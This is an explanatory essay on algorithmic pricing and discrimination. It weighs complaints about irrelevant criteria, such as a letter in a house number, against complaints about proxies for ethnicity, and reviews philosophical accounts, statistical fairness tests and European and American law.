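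A third reason is that people cannot change their ethnicity or sex. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius think this reason is weaker than it seems. People don't choose their intelligence or musical talent either, but universities and music schools may select for them. People can in theory give up their religion, yet most people find it hardly acceptable for a company to treat someone worse because of it. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius explain that belief is so close to a person's identity that nobody can reasonably expect them to change it.

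If irrelevance matters in both objections, they differ mostly in how many decisions they apply to. Some decisions require a postal code, such as where to deliver a parcel, so each use has to be judged separately. Ethnicity is suspect in nearly all decisions, so anyone who relies on it has to overcome a presumption that they are acting wrongly. Using a protected characteristic can sometimes be justified, as when a hospital offers breast cancer prevention only to women.

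This presumption comes largely from history. People have used ethnicity and sex for centuries to keep others out of jobs, homes and public office, and a new rule based on either recalls the old ones. A house number such as 83A has no such history. But opinions about which characteristics need protection change. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius mention debates over whether people with low incomes, little education or obesity suffer from the same kind of stereotyping. A postal code may also acquire a stigma if everyone in a city associates it with a bad neighbourhood.

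### Socially salient groups

Whether the second electricity company discriminates depends on what the word means. In *Wrongful Discrimination*, Lippert-Rasmussen (2025) distinguishes a generic sense, in which to discriminate is to differentiate, from what he calls group discrimination, which is treating people differently because they belong to different socially salient groups. A group is socially salient if belonging to it affects how people interact in many areas of life. Ethnicity, sex and religion, for example, affect how people fare with employers, landlords and the police, while eye colour and star signs rarely do.

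By this test, neither the letter in an address nor the combination of a car model and a postal code defines a salient group. The driver at 83A faces differentiation in the generic sense, and he needs another word for what is wrong with it.

Other philosophers think any trait can be a basis for discrimination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the example of people born in pink hospitals. It also reports Thomsen's argument that treating someone worse on such an odd basis can be objectionable even when it isn't part of a wider pattern of inequality. Eidelson prefers a neutral definition because one that excludes seemingly harmless cases may settle a moral question without argument.

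The encyclopedia also describes a narrower view, on which treating people differently counts as discrimination only if it is based on a trait that marks a disadvantaged group. This view would cover the second group of electricity customers if they were poor enough. But people with low intelligence are also poorer on average, so the view would imply that a university discriminates when it selects for intelligence, which seems odd.

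Much of this dispute is about how to define a word, and the driver pays €240 under either definition. But salience seems to matter morally, because it lets disadvantages build on one another. Someone who has trouble finding work because of her skin colour has less money when she looks for a flat. If the landlord also treats her worse because of it, she ends up in a worse neighbourhood, where the insurer charges more. The man at 83A pays his surcharge but is otherwise treated like anyone else.

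A criterion can become more salient as more companies adopt it. Lenders, landlords, insurers and utilities in the United States all use credit scores, so a low score counts against a person repeatedly. This is close to what Lippert-Rasmussen means by salience, although a credit score is otherwise nothing like an ethnicity. Creel and Hellman's argument about arbitrary decisions, which concerns many firms using the same rule, supports a similar conclusion.

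Ordinary judgements of unfairness don't follow the distinction philosophers draw. Dutch respondents rated using house numbers as less fair than using gender. But they were rating fairness, and people can find a rule unfair without calling it discrimination. Someone answering a survey question about house numbers also has little reason to consider which of two unfair rules harms society more.

### Harm, disrespect and inequality

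Lippert-Rasmussen describes three main accounts of what makes group discrimination wrong, based on harm, disrespect and unequal social relations. Each applies somewhat differently to the two electricity cases.

A customer who has to come up with €1,000 is equally badly off in both versions, so the two are equally bad if only harm to individuals counts. Some philosophers instead consider the combined harm of many discriminatory acts to people who are already worst off. On this account, the first version is worse because it adds to the disadvantages of one minority, but the second also harms the worst off if the group is poor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this account has a weakness, because one company adds so little to the total harm that it is hard to hold responsible.

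Disrespect is harder to find, since the company does not know anyone's skin colour and has no opinion about their worth. The philosopher Sophia Moreau argues that a rule can show disrespect through negligence, when its makers failed to give proper weight to the interests of the people it hurts. In the first version, the company never checked whether its rule mainly disadvantaged one ethnic group. In the second, the rule had no such effect, but the company could have checked whether a customer had paid her bills. A customer in either version could therefore accuse the company of not caring enough to check, though only the first could say that it neglected people of her ethnicity.

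In Hellman's account, whether an act is disrespectful depends on the message it sends. Firing someone because she is a woman demeans her, given how employers have treated women, but firing her because of the number of syllables in her surname does not. If people found out that the company asked mostly dark-skinned customers for ten times the usual deposit, many would hear the old insult that dark-skinned people don't pay their debts. A high deposit for drivers of a certain car would puzzle them. The driver might also feel insulted at being taken for a bad payer, but not as a member of a group that others look down on.

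In the first version, the deposit may reinforce unequal social relations if the minority already has a lower standing in society. Moreau adds two other ways of failing to treat people as equals. One is to make them consider a trait as a burden in every decision. Members of a minority may do this every day, but nobody plans their life around a letter in an address. The other is to deny people a good that they need to take part in society as equals. Electricity is surely such a good, so a company that prices people out of it may wrong them even if they are a perfect cross-section of the population.

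This last argument helps the second group, but it doesn't depend on the criterion being irrelevant. A deposit based on customers' own payment records, which are clearly relevant, would also leave some of them without electricity. The house-number surcharge, at €36 more than a flat price, is unlikely to deny anyone a basic good.

Lippert-Rasmussen thinks all three accounts explain algorithmic discrimination less well than they explain the classic cases, and that no single account is likely to cover everything. So while most people will be confident that something is wrong with the first version, the company's ignorance and its small share in the overall harm make it hard to say what.

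### Is accuracy a defence?

In the 1980s, an employee of a British medical school wrote a program to pick the best applicants. He built it to reproduce the decisions of earlier selectors. To match them, he gave negative weights to women and to applicants who were not white. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius recount how the Commission for Racial Equality, a public body, found that the school had discriminated illegally.

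A forecast of unpaid bills is different, because nobody's prejudice decides whether a customer pays, though earlier prejudice can influence it. If members of the minority fall behind on bills more often because employers discriminated against them and turned them down for better jobs, the company's forecast is correct partly because of that discrimination. The deposit then adds to the harm the victims have already suffered, which Hellman calls compounding injustice. Proving that the forecast is accurate doesn't answer her objection, because she doesn't dispute its accuracy.

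Showing that a criterion is accurate answers the complaint about irrelevance better than one about protected characteristics, because it rules out a coincidence. A customer asked for a deposit because of her car can still call the car a bad reason, but she cannot say that the company is exploiting an old injustice unless an unnoticed one explains the correlation.

The two complaints also need different tests. Ritov, Sun and Zhao (2017), in *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning*, give a general definition that covers many statistical tests for discrimination. A decision satisfies conditional parity if people who are alike in certain permitted respects, *Z*, have the same chance of each outcome whatever their protected characteristic:

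*P(high deposit | dark skin, Z) = P(high deposit | white, Z)*

The result depends heavily on what *Z* includes. If *Z* is empty, the first electricity company fails, at 67 per cent against 1 per cent. If *Z* contains the car model, postal code and birth year, the company passes perfectly, because everyone who fits the description pays €1,000 and nobody else does. Ritov and colleagues warn that the test becomes meaningless when *Z* includes a stand-in for the protected characteristic.

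Graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973 illustrate the same point. The university admitted 44 per cent of the men who applied and 35 per cent of the women. Women more often applied to departments that rejected most applicants, and when researchers compared men and women who had applied to the same department, they found a small bias in favour of women. Hardly anyone objects to putting the department into *Z* in this way, because an applicant's choice of department is an acceptable reason for a different chance of admission.

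American lending is a more disputed case. Racial differences in credit decisions largely disappear when researchers compare people with the same credit score, but the scores correlate with race. Whether lenders pass the test therefore depends on whether a credit score belongs in *Z*.

A test for ethnic discrimination starts from a list of facts that may properly make a difference. The driver at 83A, who complains of irrelevance, is disputing what belongs on that list. The second electricity company satisfies parity even with an empty *Z*, so no test of this kind will flag it. But before anyone can use the statistics to tell whether the first company discriminates, they have to decide whether a car model is a relevant ground.

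### Groups whose members never meet

An ethnic minority usually has organisations, newspapers and politicians who can take up a complaint. Drivers of one car model in one postal code have none of these, and probably don't know that the electricity company has grouped them. The sociologists Greta Krippner and Daniel Hirschman think modern scoring makes this isolation more common. Brubaker, Fourcade and colleagues discuss this argument in *Comment and Reply* (2025).

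Krippner and Hirschman contrast insurers' traditional risk classes, such as young women who drive in rural areas, with lenders' scores, which add up points for many separate attributes of each applicant. A young woman who drives in a rural area can recognise that she belongs to a risk class and demand better treatment for people like her. People who share a score of 627 may have nothing else in common, so they would find it much harder to start a movement.

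The National Organization for Women, an American campaign group, sued car insurers in Pennsylvania over the prices they charged women who drove little. It lost, but the state's regulators later banned pricing by gender, and insurers came to give mileage more weight. The organisation also planned legal action over sex discrimination in credit, but dropped the plan because the problem was no longer visible. Lenders were by then scoring combinations of behaviours, and discrimination had become much harder to prove.

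In one of the exchange's two comments, Fourcade and Healy doubt that the difference between classes and scores explains this. Using data on car accidents recorded by sex, place and seat-belt use, they show that one statistical model can yield either a table of groups or a score for each person. Insurers' classes can also be obscure, and one table that Krippner and Hirschman reproduce has 161 of them. Scores can create groups that people recognise, such as borrowers with "bad credit". Fourcade and Healy put more weight on how much behavioural data companies now collect and how quickly companies change their methods.

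The electricity company example supports their argument. Its high-deposit group is a class in Krippner and Hirschman's sense, since three facts define it and everyone in it pays the same, yet the group is invisible to its members. Rogers Brubaker, who wrote the other comment, calls such groups nonce-classifications, which serve a single purpose and then vanish. He contrasts them with lasting categories, such as race and nationality, around which people have organised.

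Outsiders can sometimes detect a pattern that the group's members cannot. Consumentenbond found the effect of the house-number letter by comparing quotes, and two neighbours could have found it by comparing theirs. The effect of a combination of facts is harder to find. With 200 car models, 4,000 postal codes and ten age bands, there are 8 million combinations, and the company could change its rule before anyone had compared them all.

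One could argue that such groups deserve protection for the same reason as ethnic minorities, because their members can't in practice leave them. A customer can easily change her car, but she won't do it to avoid a deposit if she doesn't know that her car is the reason for it. Even if she finds out, the next version of the program may use a different criterion.

This is a good argument for telling her what the criterion is, but a weaker one for forbidding it, because once she knows, she can change her car, her email provider or whatever else the company considers. Where she can't change the trait, the argument would forbid too much. Nobody can undo last year's accident, yet few people want to stop insurers from considering it. As Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius showed with intelligence and religion, whether someone can change a trait is a poor guide to whether others may hold it against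 them. Every customer also belongs to countless groups that a program might form, so protecting all of those groups would mean protecting everyone from every forecast.

### When a postal code stands for ethnicity

Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius stress that the two kinds of unfairness overlap in real cases, partly because people with an immigrant background are poorer on average in many countries. A rule that disadvantages poor people therefore also disadvantages minorities. Minorities may also get more wrong predictions, because a program by definition has less data about them and a pattern that holds for the majority may not hold for them.

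The same customer could make both complaints about Finvita, the Dutch life insurance that charged more in poorer postal codes. He may say that his neighbours' incomes are no reason to raise his premium. If people with a migration background live mostly in the postal codes with higher premiums, he may also say that the insurer charges them more as a group. He could still make the first complaint if he were the only person of his ethnicity in the country, and the second if the insurer used his own income instead of his postal code.

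Companies can also guess ethnicity from behaviour. Facebook used to infer people's "ethnic affinity" from data such as the music they liked, and in 2016 the news organisation ProPublica showed that advertisers could use this measure to choose who saw advertisements for rental housing. Facebook removed the option for housing and similar advertisements after settling with civil rights groups in 2019. Fourcade and Healy cite the legal scholar Sandra Wachter's view that such profiling is discrimination by association, because it relies on traits that correlate with ethnicity. Musical taste, which seems irrelevant to renting a flat, served here as a proxy for ethnicity, a protected characteristic.

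An Italian audit measured how birthplace, a characteristic close to ethnicity, affects the price of car insurance. In the second half of January 2024, Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues (2025), in *Testing software for non-discrimination*, sent 7,680 queries to a popular price comparison website. They compared invented drivers who differed in only one respect, such as birthplace. The table shows how much more the typical driver born elsewhere would pay than an otherwise identical driver born in Milan.

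| Place of birth | Cheapest quote | Average of the five cheapest quotes |
|---|---|---|
| Rome | €8 | €2 |
| Naples | €29 | €113 |
| China | €103 | €128 |
| Morocco | €125 | €252 |

These are medians from the tables, and some averages in the text do not match them. Chance is unlikely to explain the price differences, because when the researchers sent the same query twice, the two prices were within €5 of each other 98 per cent of the time.

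One criterion provokes both objections here. The driver born in Morocco can say that insurers charge people of his origin more. The driver born in Naples is as Italian as the one born in Milan, may live in the same street and drives the same car. His most natural question is what his place of birth has to do with his driving. (Northern prejudice against southern Italians has a long history, so he might suspect something worse.)

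The audit used a single website and had no data on claims, so it cannot show whether place of birth predicts them. That evidence would matter a good deal to the Neapolitan's complaint, but most of the Moroccan's complaint would stand either way.

Where the driver lived made an even larger difference. The cheapest quote was typically €147 higher for someone living in Naples than in Milan. Rondina and colleagues note that Milan had more accidents in 2022, and more road deaths per inhabitant. But insurers pay for claims, and the dispute over American credit scores showed that the number of claims can differ from the number of accidents.

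The Consumer Federation of America reported in 2015 that drivers in mostly African American areas often paid more for car insurance. Insurers replied that these areas had higher risks. Ritov and colleagues tested this explanation with 98,441 quotes that ProPublica had collected for an invented customer, a 30-year-old teacher with excellent credit and no accidents. Only her zip code varied. They asked whether prices still depended on the share of minority residents after accounting for insurers' average payout per car in each area.

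In California, prices showed this dependence for seven of the nine large insurers tested, but not for Mercury or Berkshire Hathaway. In Texas and in Illinois outside Chicago, it appeared for every insurer tested. So the insurers' answer is at best incomplete, though the measure of risk was crude because it covered all drivers in an area, not just careful teachers. Smoothing could also raise prices in a safe zip code because of the one next to it.

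A statistically certain dependence can be small. For one insurer's property damage cover, Ritov and colleagues estimated that white customers paid $1.54 less than the risk in their area predicted and that other customers paid $1.65 more. The estimate assumes that the insurer covered the same number of cars in every zip code, which they call clearly unrealistic. The figures are also from 2017, so they are a poor guide to prices today. A gap of about $3 would matter little to one driver, but it would still be an objectionable pattern if it held across a whole state, and complaints about ethnicity are usually about such patterns.

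### Two remedies that pull apart

To answer the complaint about irrelevance, a company has to use a more relevant criterion. The electricity company could check whether each customer has paid earlier bills instead of using the car, postal code and birth years. Suppose that 20 per cent of the dark-skinned customers and 8 per cent of the white ones have a bad payment record. The reason for the deposit is now clear to everyone, but dark-skinned customers are still two and a half times as likely to have to pay it. Although this gap is far smaller than before, someone who worries about compounding injustice will still object to it.

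To answer the complaint about ethnicity, the company has to narrow the gap between ethnic groups, but it doesn't need a better reason for choosing whom to charge. It could pick 100 of its 1,000 customers at random and ask them for €1,000. Every ethnicity would then have the same 10 per cent chance of being charged, as in the second version of the original case, but nobody could explain to the customers chosen what they had done to deserve it.

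Ritov and colleagues propose something similar for car insurance. Their method moves money between areas and adds a random amount to the premium, so that white and minority customers have the same average price and the same spread of prices. They suggest that an insurer could produce the random part by letting the premium depend slightly on "hardly relevant information about the customer or the location". Whether the house number is odd or even would work, since it probably has nothing to do with ethnicity, but Dutch respondents rated that criterion the least fair of all.

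## Does the law require criteria to be relevant?

The law mostly does not require criteria to be relevant. Companies in Europe and the United States may generally base prices on any criterion the law has not specifically restricted, so customers have no general right to have a criterion removed because they consider it irrelevant. Some European rules do use the word "relevant", however, and others entitle customers to learn which criterion was used. These rules would help the driver at 83A to different degrees.

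### Closed and open lists

Non-discrimination law usually starts from a list of protected grounds. Some of these lists are closed, meaning they name every ground the law protects. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius give the example of the EU's Employment Equality Directive, which, in employment, covers only religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act also has a closed list. According to a 2026 Federal Register notice, it covers race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age and income from public assistance. Congress lengthened the list in 1976. Neither list includes postal codes or house numbers.

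Under a closed list, the driver could claim only indirect discrimination, and he would first have to show that the surcharge falls mainly on a protected group. Zuiderveen Borgesius explains that this is hard because a customer refused on a bank's website sees neither the reason nor how the bank treated other customers. The company may not know whether its decisions disadvantage an ethnic group either, because EU data protection law restricts the recording of ethnicity. If the letter in the driver's address has no link with ethnicity or sex, he has no case.

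At the other extreme, Article 20 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights declares everyone equal before the law without naming any ground, so in theory it covers the type of car a person drives as well as their ethnicity. Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights is in between. It prohibits discrimination on "any ground such as" sex, race or religion, and its list ends with "other status". Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius call such a list semi-closed, because the European Court of Human Rights treats the named grounds as examples and interprets "other status" in their light.

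Article 14 would probably not help the driver. It applies only to the enjoyment of other Convention rights, and cheap car insurance is not obviously one of them. It also binds states, so he would have to argue that the Netherlands had failed to protect him from his insurer. The Dutch constitution bans discrimination on any ground, but the General Equal Treatment Act, which applies this principle to companies, covers only a fixed list of grounds.

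Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius want countries to adopt a general clause with a semi-closed list of grounds. People could invoke the clause directly against companies as well as public bodies. Existing laws with closed lists would stay in force. A company could defend any difference in treatment by showing that it is necessary for a legitimate aim and that the disadvantage is proportionate to that aim. Courts would require stronger reasons the more closely a ground resembled those on the list.

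They choose this design because the alternatives have serious drawbacks. Elected legislators decide what goes on a closed list, and everyone knows the rules in advance, but a company can easily evade such a list by using proxies. A fully open list leaves companies unsure what they may do and could burden courts with trivial cases, such as a slight difference in tax between two types of car. In general, Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius would also like the law to list examples of acceptable justifications. They make an exception for algorithms, because nobody could draft useful examples that cover online prices, police work and medical diagnosis.

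Under their clause, the insurer would say it uses the letter to match premiums to expected costs. In the parking example the letter does this, but not very well, because the claim rates are 6 and 5 per cent. The driver could reply that the letter is unnecessary because the insurer can ask where he parks. If the court agreed, he might get rid of the surcharge without mentioning ethnicity.

The driver might not get that far, however. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius write that a semi-closed list would let people challenge the use of a postal code or car brand directly, but they also want courts to compare new grounds with the listed ones, for instance by asking whether they reflect similar prejudice. People with a letter in their address face no such prejudice, so a court that took the comparison seriously could dismiss the driver's case before the insurer had to justify anything. If the court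 accepted every ground, the list would be open in practice, and an insurer with a hundred facts in its pricing model might have to justify each of them. The clause seems more promising for customers who pay more because they are poor, since Article 14 already mentions "property" and "social origin".

*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), an earlier study for the Council of Europe, instead recommended considering separate rules for each sector, because different values are at stake in each. This suits the complaint about irrelevance rather well, because whether a postal code is a good ground depends on the decision, and a legislature that deals only with car insurance can settle the question for that sector.

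### Place of residence in France

France has a long list of protected grounds, and in February 2014 it added place of residence. The main concern was that employers might reject applicants whose address was in a housing estate with a bad reputation. The protection also covers goods and services, but there a company may treat people differently if it has a legitimate aim and uses necessary and appropriate means.

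A French driver at number 83A could argue that the letter is part of his place of residence. The insurer would then have to justify the surcharge even if it had nothing to do with ethnicity, which is roughly the protection Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius want for everyone. The insurer would presumably cite its claims data, and a court would have to decide whether such a crude criterion is necessary.

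The French rule protects addresses mainly because of stigma rather than irrelevance. A driver charged more because of his car's colour could not rely on the rule.

### Relevant to what purpose?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes for which a company uses them. An address on an insurance application is personal data, so this requirement applies to it.

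A legal requirement of relevance can limit what companies ask of their customers. In January 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on a case about the French railway company SNCF Connect, which made people choose between "Monsieur" and "Madame" when they bought a ticket online. The company wanted to address its customers properly, but the Court did not think it needed their titles for that, because it could use a polite form that suits everyone.

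An insurer has a stronger argument than the railway. If its purpose is to forecast claims and the letter improves the forecast, the letter is relevant to that purpose. The weakness, as with the philosophers' purpose view, is that the decision-maker can choose a convenient purpose, although the GDPR requires companies to specify a legitimate one in advance.

The word "necessary" gives the driver a slightly stronger argument. He could say that the insurer does not need the letter, since the parking space would predict claims better. But the insurer has to know his address anyway, so he would in effect be asking it to collect an extra fact about him under a principle meant to limit how much companies collect.

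He could ask the insurer which data it holds about him and why, and he could complain to the Dutch data protection authority, which can stop the insurer from using the letter. His complaint would be most likely to succeed if the correlation had arisen by accident, because a letter that did not predict new claims would serve no purpose and would be hard to call relevant or necessary.

### Data from an unrelated context

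The EU's AI Act has a rule that seems to address this complaint. It bans certain kinds of social scoring, in which an AI system rates people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics. A score is unlawful if it leads to worse treatment in social contexts "unrelated to the contexts in which the data was originally generated or collected", or to worse treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a guide last updated in October 2026, the Act's original prohibitions have applied since February 2025.

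In its guidelines of February 2025, the European Commission gives the example of a life insurer that obtains a customer's spending data from a bank. The data have nothing to do with eligibility for life insurance, but an AI system uses them to recommend a refusal or a higher premium. The Commission considers this prohibited. It accepts, however, that a car insurer may charge more when a device in the car shows that the customer speeds, as long as the increase is proportionate to the risk.

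The guidelines leave open whether two contexts are related just because data from one predict outcomes in the other. In the bank example, spending data may well predict how long someone will live, for instance if they show how many cigarettes a person buys. If a good forecast were enough, the ban would have little effect on insurers. It would have more effect if the origin of the data mattered instead, and it would then resemble Walzer's argument for keeping spheres of life separate.

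Neither reading would help the driver. He gave the insurer his address when he applied for insurance, so the insurer used the letter in its original context, and living at 83A is hardly social behaviour. An ordinary pricing formula with one multiplier per fact may not count as an AI system either. The ban would be more useful to a European driver whose insurer copied the American practice of pricing by credit score, because credit data come from borrowing.

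The Act also imposes duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI used to assess people's creditworthiness, and AI used to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. Car and home insurance are not on the list. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for these systems to 2 December 2027. European Parliament Research mentions that technical standards arrived late as one reason for the delay. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks the EU has mainly gained time.

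One of these duties requires a company that uses a high-risk system to ensure that the input data under its control are "relevant and sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose. A life insurer that used AI to price by postal code, as Finvita did by simpler means, would have to comply, but it could probably do so without changing anything, because the system's purpose is to predict life expectancy and postal codes predict it.

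### What a lender may look at

The new Consumer Credit Directive goes further by describing what kind of fact is relevant. Since 20 November 2026, EU lenders have had to base their assessments on "relevant and accurate information" about the borrower's income, expenses and "other financial and economic circumstances". Examples include evidence of income, assets and debts. The information must also be necessary and proportionate to the loan. Lenders may not use especially sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity, or information from social networks.

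This is close to what ordinary borrowers seem to expect. A borrower's salary is one of her financial circumstances. Her postal code is mostly information about her neighbours' circumstances, and the directive refers to the consumer's own. An email provider may be a clue to income, as it was at the German furniture shop, but it is not itself information about income.

A lender could argue that "economic circumstances" is a broad term that includes any good indicator of someone's finances. No court has had time to settle this. Type of car could require fine distinctions, since a car's value indicates how much the owner could raise by selling it to repay a loan, while its colour does not. Some short, interest-free deferrals that shops offer their own customers also fall outside the directive, so it may not cover every online shop that lets people pay later.

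The directive also forbids discrimination on any ground in the semi-closed list in Article 21 of the EU Charter, but it allows different conditions when objective criteria justify them. The EU has thus adopted a rule for consumer credit similar to the general clause that Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius proposed.

None of this affects the price of car insurance. But if the man at 83A applied for a loan to buy the car, a lender that counted the letter in his address against him would have to argue that it is relevant information about his finances. That would be hard to argue, even if people with a letter in their address did repay less reliably.

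### "Unfair discrimination" in American insurance law

American states forbid insurance rates that are "unfairly discriminatory", but the term has a technical meaning. In Wisconsin, one rate is unfairly discriminatory in relation to another if it "clearly fails to reflect equitably the differences in expected losses and expenses". In Texas, a rate must "bear a reasonable relationship to the expected loss and expense experience among risks" and may not be based on race, creed, colour, ethnicity or national origin.

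A criterion that predicts claims normally passes such a test, whatever customers think of it. In the parking example, drivers with a letter in their address and drivers without one each pay the average cost of their class. A driver with a garage could point out that he costs only €160, but the insurer would reply that it has compared the classes it has data on. Wisconsin requires only that rates reflect the differences "with reasonable accuracy".

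An American driver in his position could still ask the state's insurance regulator to review the evidence. If the letter had matched past claims by chance, the surcharge would have no reasonable relationship to expected losses, and the regulator would have grounds to object. The same test is also a reason to object to higher margins for customers who never compare prices, because two drivers with the same expected losses and expenses would then pay different premiums.

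These statutes therefore require little more than predictive relevance. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners recommends a "rational explanation" for each fact, which is closer to what customers want, but its guidance does not change state law. Some states have banned particular criteria outright, even those that predict claims.

### The age of a car as a reason for refusal

American lenders also have a wide choice of criteria. In its July 2026 guide for examiners, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer finance, states that a creditor "may consider any information" about applicants as long as it does not intend to discriminate on a prohibited basis. But a lender that rejects an applicant must give her the specific main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them within 60 days.

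Under the *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*, the rule that implements the Act, a lender must disclose the actual reason for a refusal even if its link with creditworthiness "may not be clear to the applicant". The commentary gives "age of automobile" as an example. This wording is still in the version that took effect on 21 July 2026.

A lender that uses a scoring system has to work out which facts were the main reasons for its decision. One method acceptable under the commentary is to compare the applicant with people who only just passed. For example, if the passing score is 155, the lender would compare an applicant who scored 120 with people who scored 155 or slightly more.

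| Fact | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 60 | 62 | 2 |
| Income | 45 | 50 | 5 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| Age of automobile | 5 | 25 | 20 |

The refusal letter has to mention the car's age and probably the length of residence. The lender may not omit the car's age to avoid looking silly, or give "income" as the reason to sound more respectable.

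However, the lender does not have to explain how or why a fact counted against her. The notice can list only "length of residence", without adding that she had lived there too briefly. If it lists "age of automobile", she may not know whether her car was too old or too new, or how its age relates to repaying a loan. She also may not get a notice if the lender offers her a more expensive loan and she accepts it.

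This duty to give reasons survived the changes of 2026, but protection against indirect discrimination in lending did not. In April, the CFPB removed the "effects test" from Regulation B and declared that the Act does not recognise liability for disparate impact, the American term for indirect discrimination. In August, Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission had also stopped enforcing such claims under federal anti-discrimination law. An applicant can still find out that her car counted against her, but these agencies will not help her if the lender's use of cars happens to exclude mostly people of her ethnicity.

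The change also affects the two groups of electricity customers who had to pay a €1,000 deposit. According to the CFPB, a utility that bills customers after supplying the service is a creditor, so the ban on discrimination covers the deposits it demands. American customers in the group with an ordinary ethnic mix would have no claim, because a car model is not a prohibited basis. Under the new rule, the mostly dark-skinned group would also have no claim under this Act unless the company had meant to discriminate.

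The driver at 83A would get no notice of this kind, since an insurance premium is not credit. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires American insurers to notify customers whom they charge more because of a credit report. It would not help him, because the insurer took the letter in his house number from his application form.

### What the Dun & Bradstreet ruling adds

Since 2018, the GDPR has given people in the EU a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them, but for years it was unclear exactly what this required. A case about a €10-a-month phone contract clarified it. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), an Austrian phone company refused a customer the contract because she had failed an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, even though her credit score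 was good.

On 27 February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so handing over a complicated formula is not enough. The Court suggested that telling a person how far different data would have changed the result might be sufficient.

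A credit-scoring agency cannot refuse to explain a score merely by saying that its method is a trade secret. It has to submit the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). This matters for insurers like SNS Reaal, which cited competition when it declined to explain its prices to Consumentenbond.

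The driver would first have to show that the right applies to him. It covers decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal effects or affect a person in a similarly significant way. An online quote easily meets the first condition. It is doubtful whether €105 a year is significant enough to meet the second. A refusal to insure him would be a stronger case, because he cannot legally drive without insurance.

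If the right does apply, the insurer might have to tell him that it used the letter in his address and that without it he would have paid €200 instead of €240. This is more than an American loan applicant learns from the words "age of automobile". He still might not find out why drivers at such addresses claim more, because the ruling concerns how a company used a person's data and does not require the company to justify its choice of facts.

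The EU has created similar rights in its newer laws. Under the Consumer Credit Directive, a borrower assessed by a computer can ask for a clear explanation and a human review of the decision. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) treats the GDPR as an important guide to what that explanation must contain, because the wording is so similar. The AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role that a high-risk system played in a decision. Car insurance is not on the high-risk list, so this right does not extend to drivers seeking insurance.

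*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2017 objection by the legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale that an accurate account of a decision is of little use to someone who cannot use it to contest or correct the decision. The driver's address is correct, and in most of Europe no rule forbids the insurer to use it, so he has little to contest. He could, however, use the explanation to look for another insurer, since 28 of the 31 in Consumentenbond's comparison ignored the letter in his address.

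## What happens when such criteria are banned or replaced?

The driver at 83A can switch to an insurer that ignores the letter in his address, or a legislature could forbid all insurers from using it. Whether a ban would lower his premium depends on what else insurers know about him.

### Where the surcharge goes

In the parking example, the 100 drivers with a letter in their address cost €240 on average and the other 900 cost €200. Suppose the insurer also knows who lives in a flat. All 100 drivers with a letter do, and so do 100 drivers without one, who cost €200 like the rest. As long as the insurer can use the letter, living in a flat adds nothing to the forecast. Once the law forbids using the letter, the insurer starts charging extra for flats, because the 200 drivers who live in them cost €220 on average.

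| Driver | Letter allowed | Letter banned | Letter banned, with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat with a letter | €240 | €220 | €204 |
| Flat without a letter | €200 | €220 | €204 |
| House | €200 | €200 | €204 |

Without the letter as a criterion, the driver at 83A saves €20, half of his surcharge. A woman whose flat has no letter in its house number pays €20 more, and may well ask what her flat has to do with her driving. Nobody at the insurer has to intend this. The software looks for the best fit to past claims, so it charges more for flats because living in one helps predict whether a house number has a letter.

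Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, and *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) treats discrimination by proxy as a special case of it. The size of the shift follows from a simple formula:

*new surcharge for flats = old surcharge for flats + surcharge for the letter × difference in the share of letters*

Half the people in flats have a letter and nobody in a house does, so the surcharge for flats rises from €0 to €20 (€40 × ½).

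Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a correction. The insurer first fits a model with all the facts, including the banned one. In this example, the model has a base of €200 and adds €40 for a letter and nothing for a flat. The insurer then keeps those weights but treats every customer as having the average value of the banned fact. One driver in ten has a letter, so everyone pays €4 on top of the base, and a flat still adds nothing.

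*How do unisex rating regulations affect gender differences in insurance premiums?* (Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler, 2014) describes two drawbacks of the correction. The corrected prices predict claims less well than those of a model that leaves the banned fact out, so an insurer has no commercial reason to adopt them if the law forbids only direct use. The insurer also has to keep collecting the banned fact, which hardly matters for a house number but does for ethnicity. City, University of London's *Insurers and regulators must stamp out discrimination in insurance pricing* (2023) describes a similar method and a test on a real car insurance portfolio. Under standard pricing models, young members of one ethnic minority would have paid more than if ethnicity had no direct or indirect influence.

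Regulators can look for such shifts too. A 2023 draft regulation in Colorado compared two regression models and treated any fact whose weight changed between them as a possible source of unfair discrimination, which would include the flat in the example above.

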